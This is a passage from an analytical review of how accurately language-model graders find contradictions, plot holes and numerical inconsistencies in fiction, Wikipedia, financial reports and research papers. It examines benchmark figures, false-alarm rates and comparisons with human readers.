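On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well as people. The human score comes from nine English majors who judged 50 of the stories, with three answers per story, and a sample that small could easily be off by several points. Unlike the models, the students erred mostly by overlooking details, and they had higher precision but lower recall than the best models.

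On the long stories, most models performed close to chance. The best, o1, scored only two points higher at locating errors than a strategy of always answering "no error". These stories are still far shorter than a novel.

### More reasoning, more objections

Raising the reasoning effort from low to high barely changed o1's accuracy on the short stories, which went from 0.71 to 0.69. o3-mini's accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.63. However, the share of stories on which its verdict was right but the quoted sentences were wrong (accuracy minus the localisation score) grew from 3% to 16%, so the extra correct verdicts didn't come from finding the planted errors.

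The long stories show an extreme form of the same problem. At high effort, o3-mini's localisation score on the 200 stories was 0.07, or about 14 points. It would have earned a point for every consistent story it cleared, so it cleared at most 15 of the 103. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often stick with a suspected plot hole even though it is wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the exception. Extended thinking raised its accuracy on the short stories from 0.66 to 0.73 and its localisation score from 0.55 to 0.66. It still scored slightly lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated about a tenth as much text.

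These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. The advice to check localisation still holds, because o3-mini's results show how a score based only on yes-or-no answers can rise for the wrong reasons. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trains models on FlawedFictions but uses only that kind of score.

### What graders wrongly call a plot hole

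Many of the false alarms come from misreading characters. Graders flag a character who pretends to be kind, or who bluffs, as contradicting himself. They also lose track of who is still alive or how much time has passed, and then report a contradiction that isn't in the story. Some flag magic in a fairy tale as an inconsistency. Others read a rule too strictly. When a character said he would "not try any suit more than once", Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction because he went on to try several different suits.

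Such errors matter when researchers use a grader to measure how often AI-written stories contain plot holes. Ahuja and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second call to verify each reported plot hole, on classic tales and on modern retellings by language models. It flagged 14% of the originals and between 27% and 53% of the retellings, depending on the model that wrote them. One type of reported error is a horse talking to its owner in a modern city without anyone reacting. Some readers would call that a plot hole and others magical realism, so I would put more weight on the clearest cases. For instance, in a summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dragon falls into a year-long sleep and then chases a prince, because the summary left out the scene in which the dragon's brothers wake him.

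### ConStory-Checker

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, wanted to compare how consistently different models write. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A grader called ConStory-Checker, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, then looks for errors in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** The model searches the story for suspect passages, with a separate prompt for each of five categories: timeline and plot, characterisation, world-building, factual details, and narrative style.
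2. **Pairing.** It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. **Evidence.** For each contradiction, it records the quotations, their positions, the reason they conflict and one of 19 error types.
4. **Report.** It outputs the results in a fixed format that a program can count.

In one story, a box of books is labeled "Donations - 1983", but a character recalls her grandmother giving the books away when she was in middle school, in the late 1970s. A person can check this contradiction in seconds because the report quotes both passages.

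Some of the 19 types aren't contradictions. If a story drops a subplot or abruptly changes tone, all its statements can still be true together. The total therefore measures more than internal consistency.

To test the checker, Li, Guo and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each of five categories. The checker reported 622 errors, of which 550 were planted, so its precision was 88.4% and its recall 55.0%. Recall ranged from 62.5% for factual details to 35.0% for narrative style.

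### Did it really beat professional writers?

Two professional web-novel writers looked for errors in the same stories. Li, Guo and colleagues report that the writers' recall was 17.1%, although the breakdown by category gives an average of 13.9%. The researchers conclude that the checker is more comprehensive and reliable than human judgment.

The working conditions make this a weak comparison. The writers earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days. Even if they worked twelve hours a day, they had about seven minutes to read each story in full and, for every error, write down two quotations, a category, a subtype and an explanation. At 250 words a minute, reading about 1,800 words would fill those seven minutes and leave no time for writing. Reading a story of the length that ConStory-Bench asks for would take more than half an hour. The result shows that hurried, badly paid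 readers miss most errors, but it is little evidence of what a careful editor would find.

The precision figure may be too low, because Qwen3-235B presumably also made mistakes it wasn't asked to make, and the answer key didn't include them. On the main benchmark, the checker reported an average of 0.27 errors per story by this model. At that rate, it would report about 54 errors in 200 stories with nothing planted in them. It actually made 72 reports outside the answer key. If most of these were real errors, which someone could check by reading them, the true precision is well above 0.884.

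However, precision could also be lower on ordinary stories. Each test story had five planted errors, whereas the checker reports less than one error per story for every model on the benchmark. With fewer real errors to find, the same number of false alarms makes up a larger share of the reports.

### Ranking models with a checker that misses 45% of errors

GPT-5 had the fewest reported errors on ConStory-Bench, with 0.113 per 10,000 words, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.305 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.520. These figures are probably too low, since the checker misses many errors, but the ranking could still be right. If the checker caught 55% of every model's errors and raised no false alarms, every count would shrink by the same factor, leaving the ranking unchanged.

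The checker's recall varies with the type of error. Its recall on factual details is 1.8 times its recall on style, so two models with equally many errors could get scores that differ by a factor of 1.8 because they make different kinds. A model whose contradictions are subtle will also look better than one whose contradictions are obvious. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score is 4.6 times GPT-5's, and differences in recall are unlikely to explain all of that gap. But GLM-4.6, Qwen3-32B, Ring-1T and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp all scored between 0.528 and 0.541, which is too close to rank them.

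Small samples make this worse. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same checker to test a system that tracks a story's state while writing it, with only 20 stories per setting. In stories of at least 3,000 words, the small model GPT-5.4-nano had an error density of 0.0 and GPT-5 had one of 0.314. Given the story lengths, GPT-5's score corresponds to two reported errors across all 20 stories. A checker with a recall of 55% has a 20% chance of missing both errors (0.45 × 0.45), so GPT-5.4-nano may well have made just as many. The paper also reports that ConWriter reduced GPT-5's error density by 78%, which appears to be a drop from two errors to one, in stories that were also longer.

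### Contradictions the author intended

ConStory-Checker treats every contradiction as an error, and Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't recognise a surprise ending or information the author deliberately held back. For example, a narrator might write in chapter one that she spent the night of the murder at home, then admit in chapter twenty that she was at the scene. The two statements conflict just as they would if the author had forgotten the first one.

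Under the definition above, the confession removes the alibi from F, because the alibi was never true in the story. A grader can often tell a twist from a mistake, because the text usually explains a twist. It would help to require the grader to show that nothing else in the story resolves the conflict, as VeriSpec does for rules.

That wouldn't settle every case. Some authors deliberately write stories that defy logic and never explain them. Others make harmless mistakes. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson's war wound two locations, and the Sherlock Holmes stories still work. FlawedFictions counts both harmless and serious plot holes.

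These false alarms do little harm when an author is checking a draft, because the author knows which contradictions are deliberate. They matter more when a grader ranks writers, since a model that writes more unreliable narrators would look less consistent.

### Stories as long as a novel

The best evidence on newer graders comes from Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. They adapted ConStory-Bench to stories of up to 100,000 words and replaced its grader, o4-mini, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. To check that the new grader could still use information from the beginning of a novel, they inserted one pair of openly contradictory statements into each of 120 stories. The two statements were up to about 101,000 words apart.

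DeepSeek-V4-Pro found all 120 contradictions, at every story length and distance between the contradictory statements. A weaker grader had found 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in those of 50,000 to 100,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result is far better than the near-chance results that Ahuja and colleagues got in 2025 on stories averaging about 2,700 words, but the task was also much easier. The planted statements were explicit, and each pair shared a marker that appeared nowhere else in the story. Wan and Chen say the test doesn't show how well graders find subtle contradictions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also raised false alarms. Of the 24 control stories, in which the two inserted statements were compatible, it reported the specific type of contradiction being tested in 25% and some kind of error in 79%, mostly a shift in style caused by the inserted text.

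A grader that can recall a fact from the first chapter of a book may still be unable to list every error in it. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded whole stories written by an earlier version of Wan and Chen's writing system, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. Reported contradictions grew only two and a half times while length grew fivefold, so the longest stories seemed the most consistent for their length. Wan and Chen attribute this to the grader's inability to list every contradiction in such a long text. They therefore count only errors that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while the grader uses the entire story as evidence.

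The wording of the instructions had a large effect. The adapted prompt told the grader to report only errors that came after a marker in the text. For 10,000-word stories, Wan and Chen compared a version that had no marker, which made the instruction impossible to follow, and one that had the marker before the first chapter. Adding the marker nearly tripled the number of reports, while precision stayed about the same. Of the real errors found with either version, the grader reported about 38% without the marker and 91% with it.

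Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even with the same grader. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* also used DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ConStory-Bench, and its scores ranged from 0.185 to 1.35 errors per 10,000 words. Wan and Chen's scores for stories of 10,000 words ranged from 4.5 to 9.6 on their more conservative count. Different models wrote the stories, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

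Rankings within one study may be more reliable. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, human readers counted errors for three of the writing systems and got 0.095, 0.096 and 0.289, compared with the grader's 0.185, 0.200 and 0.385. The order is the same, but the readers counted far fewer errors. Either the grader flagged many errors that weren't there or the readers missed many that were.

### Contradictions between Wikipedia articles

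A large collection of articles, such as Wikipedia, is harder to search than a novel because it doesn't fit into one prompt. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) start from a single fact and check whether anything else in Wikipedia contradicts it. For example, in one article François de Bourbon-Montpensier receives the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dates the title's creation 23 years earlier.

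This differs from ordinary fact-checking, where the search can stop once it turns up good evidence for a claim. A grader can prove that a fact is inconsistent by finding one conflicting passage, but it can never quite prove that a fact is consistent, because even after it finds supporting evidence, the next article may contradict it.

The CLAIRE system alternates between searching and judging. A search program retrieves 15 passages for each query, and a second step ranks them by relevance. The language model reads them and chooses what to search for next, with a limit of ten steps in all. It can also look up details to tell apart people or places with the same name, or get an explanation of a technical term. Finally, it gives the fact being checked an inconsistency score between 0 and 1, along with the evidence for a person to review.

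Semnani and colleagues used CLAIRE to build a test set, WikiCollide. They split passages from important Wikipedia articles into 89,300 short facts and used a simple search-and-filter step to find those most likely to have a contradiction. Annotators then examined the evidence CLAIRE collected. The final set has 955 facts, 331 of them inconsistent. Of the inconsistencies, 54.7% involve numbers, and in many of these the two figures differ by just one, often in a date.

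On the test half of WikiCollide, CLAIRE with GPT-4o had an accuracy of 69.3%. Always answering "consistent" would score 59.0%, because that is the share of facts that are consistent. Given one inconsistent and one consistent fact chosen at random, CLAIRE scores the inconsistent one higher about 75% of the time (an AUROC of 75.1%). A much simpler system that searched once and judged all the passages together had an accuracy of 69.0%, so CLAIRE's repeated searching hardly improved the verdicts. CLAIRE's figures may also be too high, because if it failed to find a contradiction while the annotators were working, they probably labelled the fact consistent, and the test then counts the same miss as a correct answer. The models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.1, so a current model would probably do better.

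Many of CLAIRE's false alarms resemble those graders raise on fiction. It sometimes treats two people's opposing beliefs, or facts about different periods, as a contradiction. It also confuses people who share a name, and flags harmless rounding or two translations of the same album title.

### How much of Wikipedia contradicts itself?

To estimate how many facts in the English Wikipedia are inconsistent, Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 drawn at random. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 as inconsistent. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the 656 facts that CLAIRE didn't flag.

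When two facts contradict each other, both count as inconsistent even though one may be right, so the 3.3% figure is not the share of Wikipedia's facts that are false. The rates by subject are hard to reconcile with this overall figure. Semnani and colleagues report 17.7% for history and describe mathematics as markedly lower at 5.6%, but even 5.6% is well above the 3.3% average.

Only about half of CLAIRE's reports of contradictions were correct (23 of 44), even though it wrongly flagged just 21 of the 677 consistent facts, or about 3%. Real contradictions are so rare that even this low rate of false alarms produces nearly as many false reports as true ones. That is acceptable for a tool that suggests places to look, but not for one that edits articles by itself.

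Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE in this role. Each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. On average, they found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE. The sample was small, and Semnani and colleagues chose articles that they knew contained several inconsistencies. An editor working on a typical article would have fewer to find and would spend more of the time dismissing false alarms.

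Contradictions in Wikipedia also affect the tests that researchers build from it. FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, labels claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" conflict with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. A grader that finds the conflicting passage and answers "refuted" is marked wrong.

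## How well do graders catch numbers that disagree?

In ContraDoc, GPT-4 located numerical contradictions more often than any other type, but many of them were two versions of the same sentence with different figures. Contradictions in a financial report or research paper may be harder to catch, because the figures that should agree may be in a paragraph and a table forty pages apart, in different units, and the grader may have to calculate one of them from several others.

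### The steps of a numerical check

Suppose an annual report puts revenue growth at 12%, "to $48.2 million in the year to June 2025". A table near the end lists revenue in thousands of dollars, with 43,870 for the year to June 2024 and 48,213 for the year to June 2025. The growth rate is (48,213 − 43,870) / 43,870, or 9.9%, so the 12% is a numerical inconsistency. A grader has to get five things right to find it:

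| Step | In this example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find the figures | Pick out 12%, $48.2 million and the two table entries | The grader skips the table, or the PDF conversion garbles it |
| Match them | Recognise that the sentence and the table are both about the whole company's revenue | The grader compares the company's revenue with one division's |
| Align units and periods | Convert thousands to millions and check that both years end in June | The grader compares a year to June with a calendar year |
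| Recalculate | Divide the increase by the 2024 figure | The grader divides by the 2025 figure and gets 9.0%, or makes a slip in the arithmetic |
| Allow for rounding | Accept 48.2 for 48.213, but not 12% for 9.9% | The grader reports the harmless difference or excuses the real one |

Checking a growth rate requires allowing for rounding. If the table had listed only $43.9 million and $48.2 million, the first amount could be anywhere from $43.85 million to $43.95 million, and the second from $48.15 million to $48.25 million. The true growth rate could then be anywhere between 9.6% and 10.0%, so a reported 10% would be consistent with the table, but 12% would still be wrong.

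A model can avoid simple arithmetic slips by writing out a formula and letting a program evaluate it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for such formulas. In the prompt's example, a company cancels 5.76 million shares, which is 0.41% of its share capital, and the total falls from 1.411 billion shares to 1.405 billion. The model should output "1.411 − 5.76/1000 = 1.405" and "1.411 × 0.41% = 5.76/1000". Neither equation is exact, because the left side of the first is 1.40524, and 0.41% of 1.411 billion is 5.785 million, not 5.76 million. Both differences are within rounding, so a program that checked for exact equality would report two errors in a correct sentence.

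A program also can't check whether the formula compares the right things. In the abstract of their paper on errors in AI papers, Bianchi and colleagues report that their checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identifies. Later in the paper, they report that it proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and that 157 of those fixes were correct. The share of mistakes that received a correct fix is therefore 157/240, or 65.4%. The abstract's figure is 157/207, the share of proposed fixes that were correct. A program asked to compute 157/207 would return 75.8% and pass the abstract.

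*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) includes a checking prompt that covers the matching step. For every value that a text copies from a table, the model has to check that the value exists in the table and belongs to the right entity, row or column. If the annual report above gave the 2024 revenue as $48.2 million, that figure would pass the first check but fail the second.

### When two figures differ, is it a mistake?

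Deciding whether two figures report the same quantity can take a lot of judgment. ConStory-Bench, the story-writing test, ranks the models on each prompt by a score that rewards long stories with few errors, then averages each model's ranks. In the March 2026 preprint by Li, Guo and colleagues, GPT-5's average rank is 2.80 in the text and 3.05 in the results table. Both figures have the same name, and rounding can't explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rank also differs, at 4.54 in the text and 4.9 in the table.

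Most likely, someone updated the table but not the text. Both ranks are worse in the table, which would happen if it covered more models, since adding a model to a comparison can't improve the ranks of the others. In that case, each figure may have been correct when it was written. A grader should still report the mismatch because a reader can't tell which figure to use, but the grader can't tell which one is wrong.

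The project's website has a simpler error. It divides the test's prompts into four types, with 748, 429, 419 and 394 prompts, and gives the total as 2,000, but the four counts add up to 1,990. The percentages beside them add up to 99.6%. Rounding can't explain that gap, because rounding four percentages to one decimal place can shift their sum by at most 0.2 points. In the preprint, 1,990 is also the number of stories GPT-5 completed, so the four counts may come from its output rather than the full list of prompts.

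Two figures can conflict even when neither is a misprint. He et al. instructed the checkers of their test documents to leave no more than four errors in each. The finished set has 4,123 errors in 973 documents, an average of 4.2, which is above that limit. Perhaps the checkers didn't always follow the instruction. To notice the conflict, a grader has to connect a rule in an appendix with an average in a table, and know that an average can't exceed the maximum.

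### Financial documents

FinED-Bench tests how well graders find errors in 973 financial documents. The documents are mostly in Chinese, date from after February 2025 and range from short research reports to bond prospectuses. The errors fall into 15 types in three groups. General knowledge errors include impossible dates such as 30 February, and financial knowledge errors include misused terms. Financial reasoning errors include contradictory statements, conflicting clauses, numerical inconsistencies and wrong calculations. In one wrong calculation, the document gives annual demand for hip joints as 285,995 units, but its figures for the three types of joint add up to only 276,609 because one figure is missing its last digit.

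To make the errors, He and colleagues had financial experts list typical mistakes, then had GPT-4o write similar ones into fragments of the documents. For numerical inconsistencies, they joined paragraphs that shared figures or terms, including some from opposite ends of a document. GPT-4o then re-examined each error in context. Three experts from a team of five also reviewed each error, and the team removed the unsuitable ones.

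A grader scores a hit only if it quotes the faulty sentence and names the correct type of error. GPT-4o did best of the models in the main test, with an F1 of 48.34%, compared with 63.63% for people. It did worst on reasoning errors:

| Grader | Reasoning errors: precision | Reasoning errors: recall | Reasoning errors: F1 | All errors: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.42% | 57.35% | 38.00% | 48.34% |
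| Qwen3-14B | 40.73% | 22.63% | 29.10% | 43.15% |
| People | 84.62% | 44.00% | 57.89% | 63.63% |

The F1 scores don't show how differently GPT-4o and the people worked. For every 100 reasoning errors in the documents, GPT-4o would make about 202 reports, 57 of them right. The people would make 52 reports, 44 of them right. GPT-4o would therefore find 13 more errors but raise about 137 more false alarms. The people, who read a sample of 100 documents, were two second-year finance students, so an experienced auditor might do much better.

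GPT-4o's precision was even lower on errors involving numbers. It caught 60% of the numerical inconsistencies, but only 9.5% of its reports of this type were correct. For wrong calculations, its recall was 22.2% and its precision 6.25%. (The printed F1 for wrong calculations is 9.16%, but this recall and precision give 9.76%.) Part of the difficulty may be telling whether two numbers refer to the same thing. One of FinED-Bench's examples of a numerical inconsistency is a tax rate of 6% in one place and 8% in another, but a long document could easily mention two tax rates that apply to different things.

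Some false alarms don't come from comparing numbers. GPT-4o flagged the year in a sentence about a company's first-quarter report for 2025 as an impossible date, presumably because its training data ended earlier. Other supposed false alarms may have been correct. If GPT-4o quotes a wrong total but labels it a numerical inconsistency instead of a calculation error, its answer is counted as both a false alarm and a miss. He and colleagues also counted 187 errors in 50 real financial documents, nearly four per document, so some false alarms may be natural errors that the answer key doesn't list.

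The test also helps GPT-4o because GPT-4o wrote the errors, and each one was included only if GPT-4o then recognised it as an error. Mistakes that it can't detect even in a short fragment therefore had little chance of getting in, so its lead over the other models is hard to interpret.

### Longer documents and newer models

Scores were much lower on the longer kinds of document. The best F1 by any model was 59.68% on industry research reports and 58.07% on stock research reports, the two shortest kinds. It fell to 44.61% on tender announcements, 16.66% on company bylaws, 14.76% on prospectuses for share listings and 9.52% on bond prospectuses. Length is probably not the only reason, because He and colleagues planted different errors in different kinds of document. Research reports got more errors in dates, units and calculations, while contracts and legal documents got more conflicting clauses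 and wrong legal references. Regulatory documents were an exception, at 50.0%, and He and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar regulations in training.

Cutting a long document into pieces may not help, since a grader that reads one piece at a time can't compare a figure in the first chapter with one in the last. He and colleagues tried eight ways of prompting five model set-ups from the Qwen3 family. The best, with an average F1 of 30.64%, was to show the model the whole document with a few examples and ask for every type of error at once.

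Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-14B's precision on reasoning errors from 16.32% to 40.73% and its recall from 16.96% to 22.63%. On stories, by contrast, more reasoning led o3-mini to make more false objections. Training on similar errors raised Qwen3-14B's overall F1 from 43.15% to 53.85%. However, the same procedure produced the training and test examples, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with how GPT-4o writes mistakes.

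He and colleagues ran the GPT models in May 2025, when GPT-4o was already a year old. They later tested GPT-5 on a small English set of 56 documents with 198 errors. Its precision was 57.25%, its recall 50.00% and its F1 53.38%. Qwen3-14B scored 44.52% on the same set, close to its score on the Chinese documents, so the two sets may be about equally hard. If so, GPT-5 would be a modest improvement on GPT-4o overall, with far fewer false alarms.

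### A checker for AI papers

Bianchi and colleagues reduced false alarms by having a model check its own reports. In their Correctness Checker, GPT-5 first reads a paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. A second GPT-5 call re-examines each one, discards those it judges to be false alarms and marks any that could affect the paper's results. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then sorts the mistakes by where they occur. The process costs less than $0.50 per paper.

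The precision of 83.2% (263 confirmed mistakes out of 316) is much higher than anything on FinED-Bench, but it comes from a selected group of papers. Bianchi and colleagues drew the 60 papers from those in which the checker had already reported at least one potentially serious mistake, about a quarter to a third of all the papers, depending on the venue. Precision may be lower in the rest. Apparently only one of the researchers read each paper, and knowing that their own checker had flagged the passage could have made them more likely to agree.

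The checker found 60.0% of the planted mistakes, close to the 64% that Lovering and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on longer documents. It found 66.7% of those in mathematics and formulas, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in text and 53.8% in cross-references, such as a mention of the wrong equation. With an average of 22 or 23 planted mistakes per category, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that GPT-5 had no special trouble with tables.

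Mistakes in tables and figures, including disagreements with the text, made up 9.3% of everything the checker reported in 2,500 papers, or roughly one for every two papers. In a paper on simulated robots, for example, the text gives 500 optimisation steps from each starting point, but a table gives 1,000. The human reviewer agreed that this was a mistake and considered it minor.

False alarms often began in the first step, when the checker found the figures. The checker received text that a program had extracted from a PDF, and in one paper the program had dropped a square root sign. A correct error bound proportional to 1/√n became 1/n, and the checker reported it as wrong. A lost minus sign or decimal point would cause a similar false alarm in a table. Bianchi and colleagues found such cases fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanation.

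### Numbers in charts and tables

Many of the numbers in a research paper appear only in charts, where a grader has to read them from an image. The inconsistencies in *PRISMM-Bench* all involve a figure, table or equation, and the most common kinds are conflicts within a single figure (23.7%) and between a figure and the text (21.9%). Some of the inconsistencies are mismatched labels or symbols rather than conflicting numbers.

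In the main task, the model sees part of a paper and picks the correct description of the inconsistency from four options, so guessing scores 25%. In a second task it picks the right correction, and in a third it picks the figure or table that conflicts with the one shown. Across all the tasks, 21 models averaged between 27.8% and 53.9%, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored highest.

Scores fell as the model had more to search through:

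| Model, choosing the right description | Only the conflicting parts | Whole page | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 63.8% | 58.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 54.7% | 39.8% |

The first column tests only matching and comparing, because someone has already found the figures. GPT-5 failed on more than a third of these questions, even though it was told there was an inconsistency and had four descriptions to choose from. Its score fell another 17 points when it had to find the conflicting parts in the whole paper. Some of that drop may come from small text, since the whole paper went in as five images with several pages on each.

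In an early version of the multiple-choice test, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right description 57.6% of the time from the wording of the options alone, without seeing the paper. The researchers therefore rewrote the options in a rigid format with separate fields for the claim and the evidence, and the score without the paper fell to 34.0%.

The test doesn't show whether people or models are better at finding inconsistencies. Eight experienced computer science researchers answered ten questions each in the original wording. They scored 27.5% without the paper, 77.5% with only the conflicting parts and 65.0% with the whole paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the same wording, scoring 81.6% with the conflicting parts and 83.8% with the whole paper, but it also scored 70.1% without the paper. With the rigid format, it scored 37.8% on those questions with the whole paper and 37.3% without it.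 No people were tested with the rigid format, which may itself be harder to understand. The researchers' scores also rest on only 40 answers for each amount of context.

### Does running code help?

The newest results are much better, at least for numbers in the text of short papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, none longer than 20 pages. Each paper got a subtle, a clear and a blatant numerical error, each in a separate copy. The subtle error is a figure in the abstract that differs from the body in the second decimal place. Clear errors include swapped digits, and blatant ones include percentages that add up to more than 100%.

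Some graders received a one-sentence request to write a referee report. Others received 978 lines of detailed instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of the numerical errors that each one found:

| Grader | Short request: astrophysics | Short request: machine learning | Detailed instructions: astrophysics | Detailed instructions: machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 79.5% | 91.1% |
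| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 55.6% | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 4.4% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 42.2% | 42.2% | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| Skepthical | – | – | 80.0% | 91.1% |

Gemini's jump from 4.4% to 57.8% shows that a low score can greatly understate what a model can find. A referee report mostly assesses whether a paper's argument holds up, so a model that detects a wrong decimal may reasonably leave it out. The grader has to be told what to look for, as GPT-4 did on ContraDoc.

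Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could write and run programs. With the detailed instructions, it found 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers than the same model did in a single call. With the short request, it had the same tools but wrote no programs on those papers. On the machine-learning papers, tools added only about two points, well within chance. Claude Code could also go back over a paper several times, so the programs may not account for all of the gain in astrophysics.

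Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, a reviewing system that always uses Python to check numerical statements. It found about the same share of numerical errors as GPT-5.5 did by reading, with 80.0% against 79.5% in astrophysics and 91.1% for both in machine learning. If arithmetic were the main obstacle, Skepthical should have done clearly better, so it more likely missed errors because it didn't extract the right figures or didn't compare them. Code is still worth using because a person can read the program and run it again, which they can't do with a model's mental arithmetic. For this reason, Zubeldia and colleagues argue that the scores understate the value of running code.

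These percentages are imprecise because each field had only about 45 numerical errors. One error is worth about two points, and the better graders' scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way. A panel of three language models decided whether each review had mentioned the planted error, and a person checked the panel's decisions for only one paper.

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues ran the graders on copies with no planted errors. On the astrophysics papers, less than 9% of each grader's reports were clearly false, except for two small open models. On the machine-learning papers, the rate was 11.5% to 22.7% for the three models with detailed instructions and no tools, and 4.0% for Skepthical. These rates cover every kind of error, and reports of mathematical errors made up half of the false alarms.

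GPT-4.1 turned each report of a numerical inconsistency into a calculation, a second call checked that the figures were in the paper, and a program ran the calculation. This procedure reliably catches bad arithmetic, but it could accept a report that compares figures for different things. For example, if a grader compares a company's revenue with that of one division, the report could pass because both figures are in the document and they differ.

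The rates also can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's precision of 9.5% on numerical inconsistencies in FinED-Bench. He et al. counted every reported inconsistency missing from their answer key as false, while Zubeldia et al. counted only the clearly wrong ones as false, not the ambiguous ones. The first method tends to understate a grader's precision, and the second tends to overstate it.

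## How do graders decide that a claim is unsupported?

A grader can prove a contradiction by quoting two passages, but to show that a claim is unsupported, it has to search the entire text and find no support. If it overlooks a passage, it can miss a contradiction or wrongly report that a supported claim is unsupported.

As with contradictions in Wikipedia, even a low rate of false alarms matters, because most claims in a careful document are supported. If 190 of a report's 200 claims are supported and the grader fails to find support for 5% of those, about half of the claims it flags will be false alarms.

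*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained search programs to find the passages in a research paper that bear on a claim from its abstract or introduction. The most thorough program usually put a relevant passage at or near the top of its list, but its first 20 results included only 48% of the relevant passages on average. Those results are often enough to show that a claim has some support, but they are a poor basis for judging how strong that support is, because the missing passages could include the best experiment or an important exception.

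Finding the right passages doesn't help if the grader can't read them all. *Peerify* (2026) tests graders on claims that reviewers make about research papers. The entailment models it tested could read only 512 tokens of evidence, which cut off most of the passages the search had found. Their macro-F1 (the average F1 score across labels) never exceeded 0.24, while the best language models scored 0.45 to 0.50 on claims that the manuscript could settle.

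### Checking one claim at a time

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Gather passages that might support or contradict each claim.
3. Label each claim supported, contradicted or not addressed.
4. Combine the labels into a verdict on the whole text.

Here is another invented library report, with two sentences of results followed by four conclusions:

> The library ran a ten-week reading course for 105 adults, who had all scored between 50 and 70 on an entry test. Ninety of them took the test again in the last week, and their average score rose from 61 to 68. The average score of those who took both tests rose by seven points. Everyone who enrolled took the final test. People who read often tend to have larger vocabularies. The course improves reading for adults at every level.

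| Conclusion | Evidence in the report | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The average score rose by seven points | It went from 61 to 68 | Supported |
| Everyone took the final test | Only 90 of the 105 did | Contradicted |
| People who read often tend to have larger vocabularies | None | Not addressed |
| The course improves reading for adults at every level | Scores rose, but nobody started below 50 or above 70, and there was no comparison group | None of the three fits |

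The claim about vocabulary is true, but nothing in the report supports it. The last claim overstates its evidence, so a grader can split it further. The report supports the claim that scores rose during the course. It doesn't show whether weaker and stronger readers would benefit too, or whether the course caused the rise, since people may do better on a test the second time anyway.

How finely a grader splits a text into claims can change the score it gives. If it splits a report into four claims and finds one supported, the score is 25%. If it then splits the last claim into three and finds two of the six supported, the score rises to 33%, although the report hasn't changed.

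A stricter rule is to fail the whole text if any claim lacks support. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) applies this rule to answers that models write about a document, but exempts claims that don't need support. Longer answers are more likely to fail under this rule. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, a fully supported answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of failing (1 − 0.98²⁰).

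Some graders use only two labels. *ThinknCheck* (2026) generated its training data by prompting a model to reason briefly and then answer "yes" or "no" to whether a document implies a claim, using only the facts in the document. Claims that the document contradicts and claims that it doesn't address both get a "no". An editor would want to distinguish them, because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while an unaddressed one may only need a reference.

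A grader may mislabel a claim because it didn't find the right passages or because it misjudged the passages it had. *Peerispect* (2026) separates these two causes by testing a checker on 500 claims from manuscripts, once with the right passages supplied and once with passages the system has to find.

### Support in the text or in a source

A conclusion needs support from the data in its own document, and a summary needs support from the article it summarises. If a summary accurately repeats an article's exaggerated conclusion, the article supports the summary even though the article's data don't support the conclusion.

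A true statement can also fail a test of whether the source supports it. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is correct but unfaithful to the passage.

Tests of support differ in where the evidence has to be. LLM-AggreFact, for example, combines eleven datasets that pair claims with source documents.

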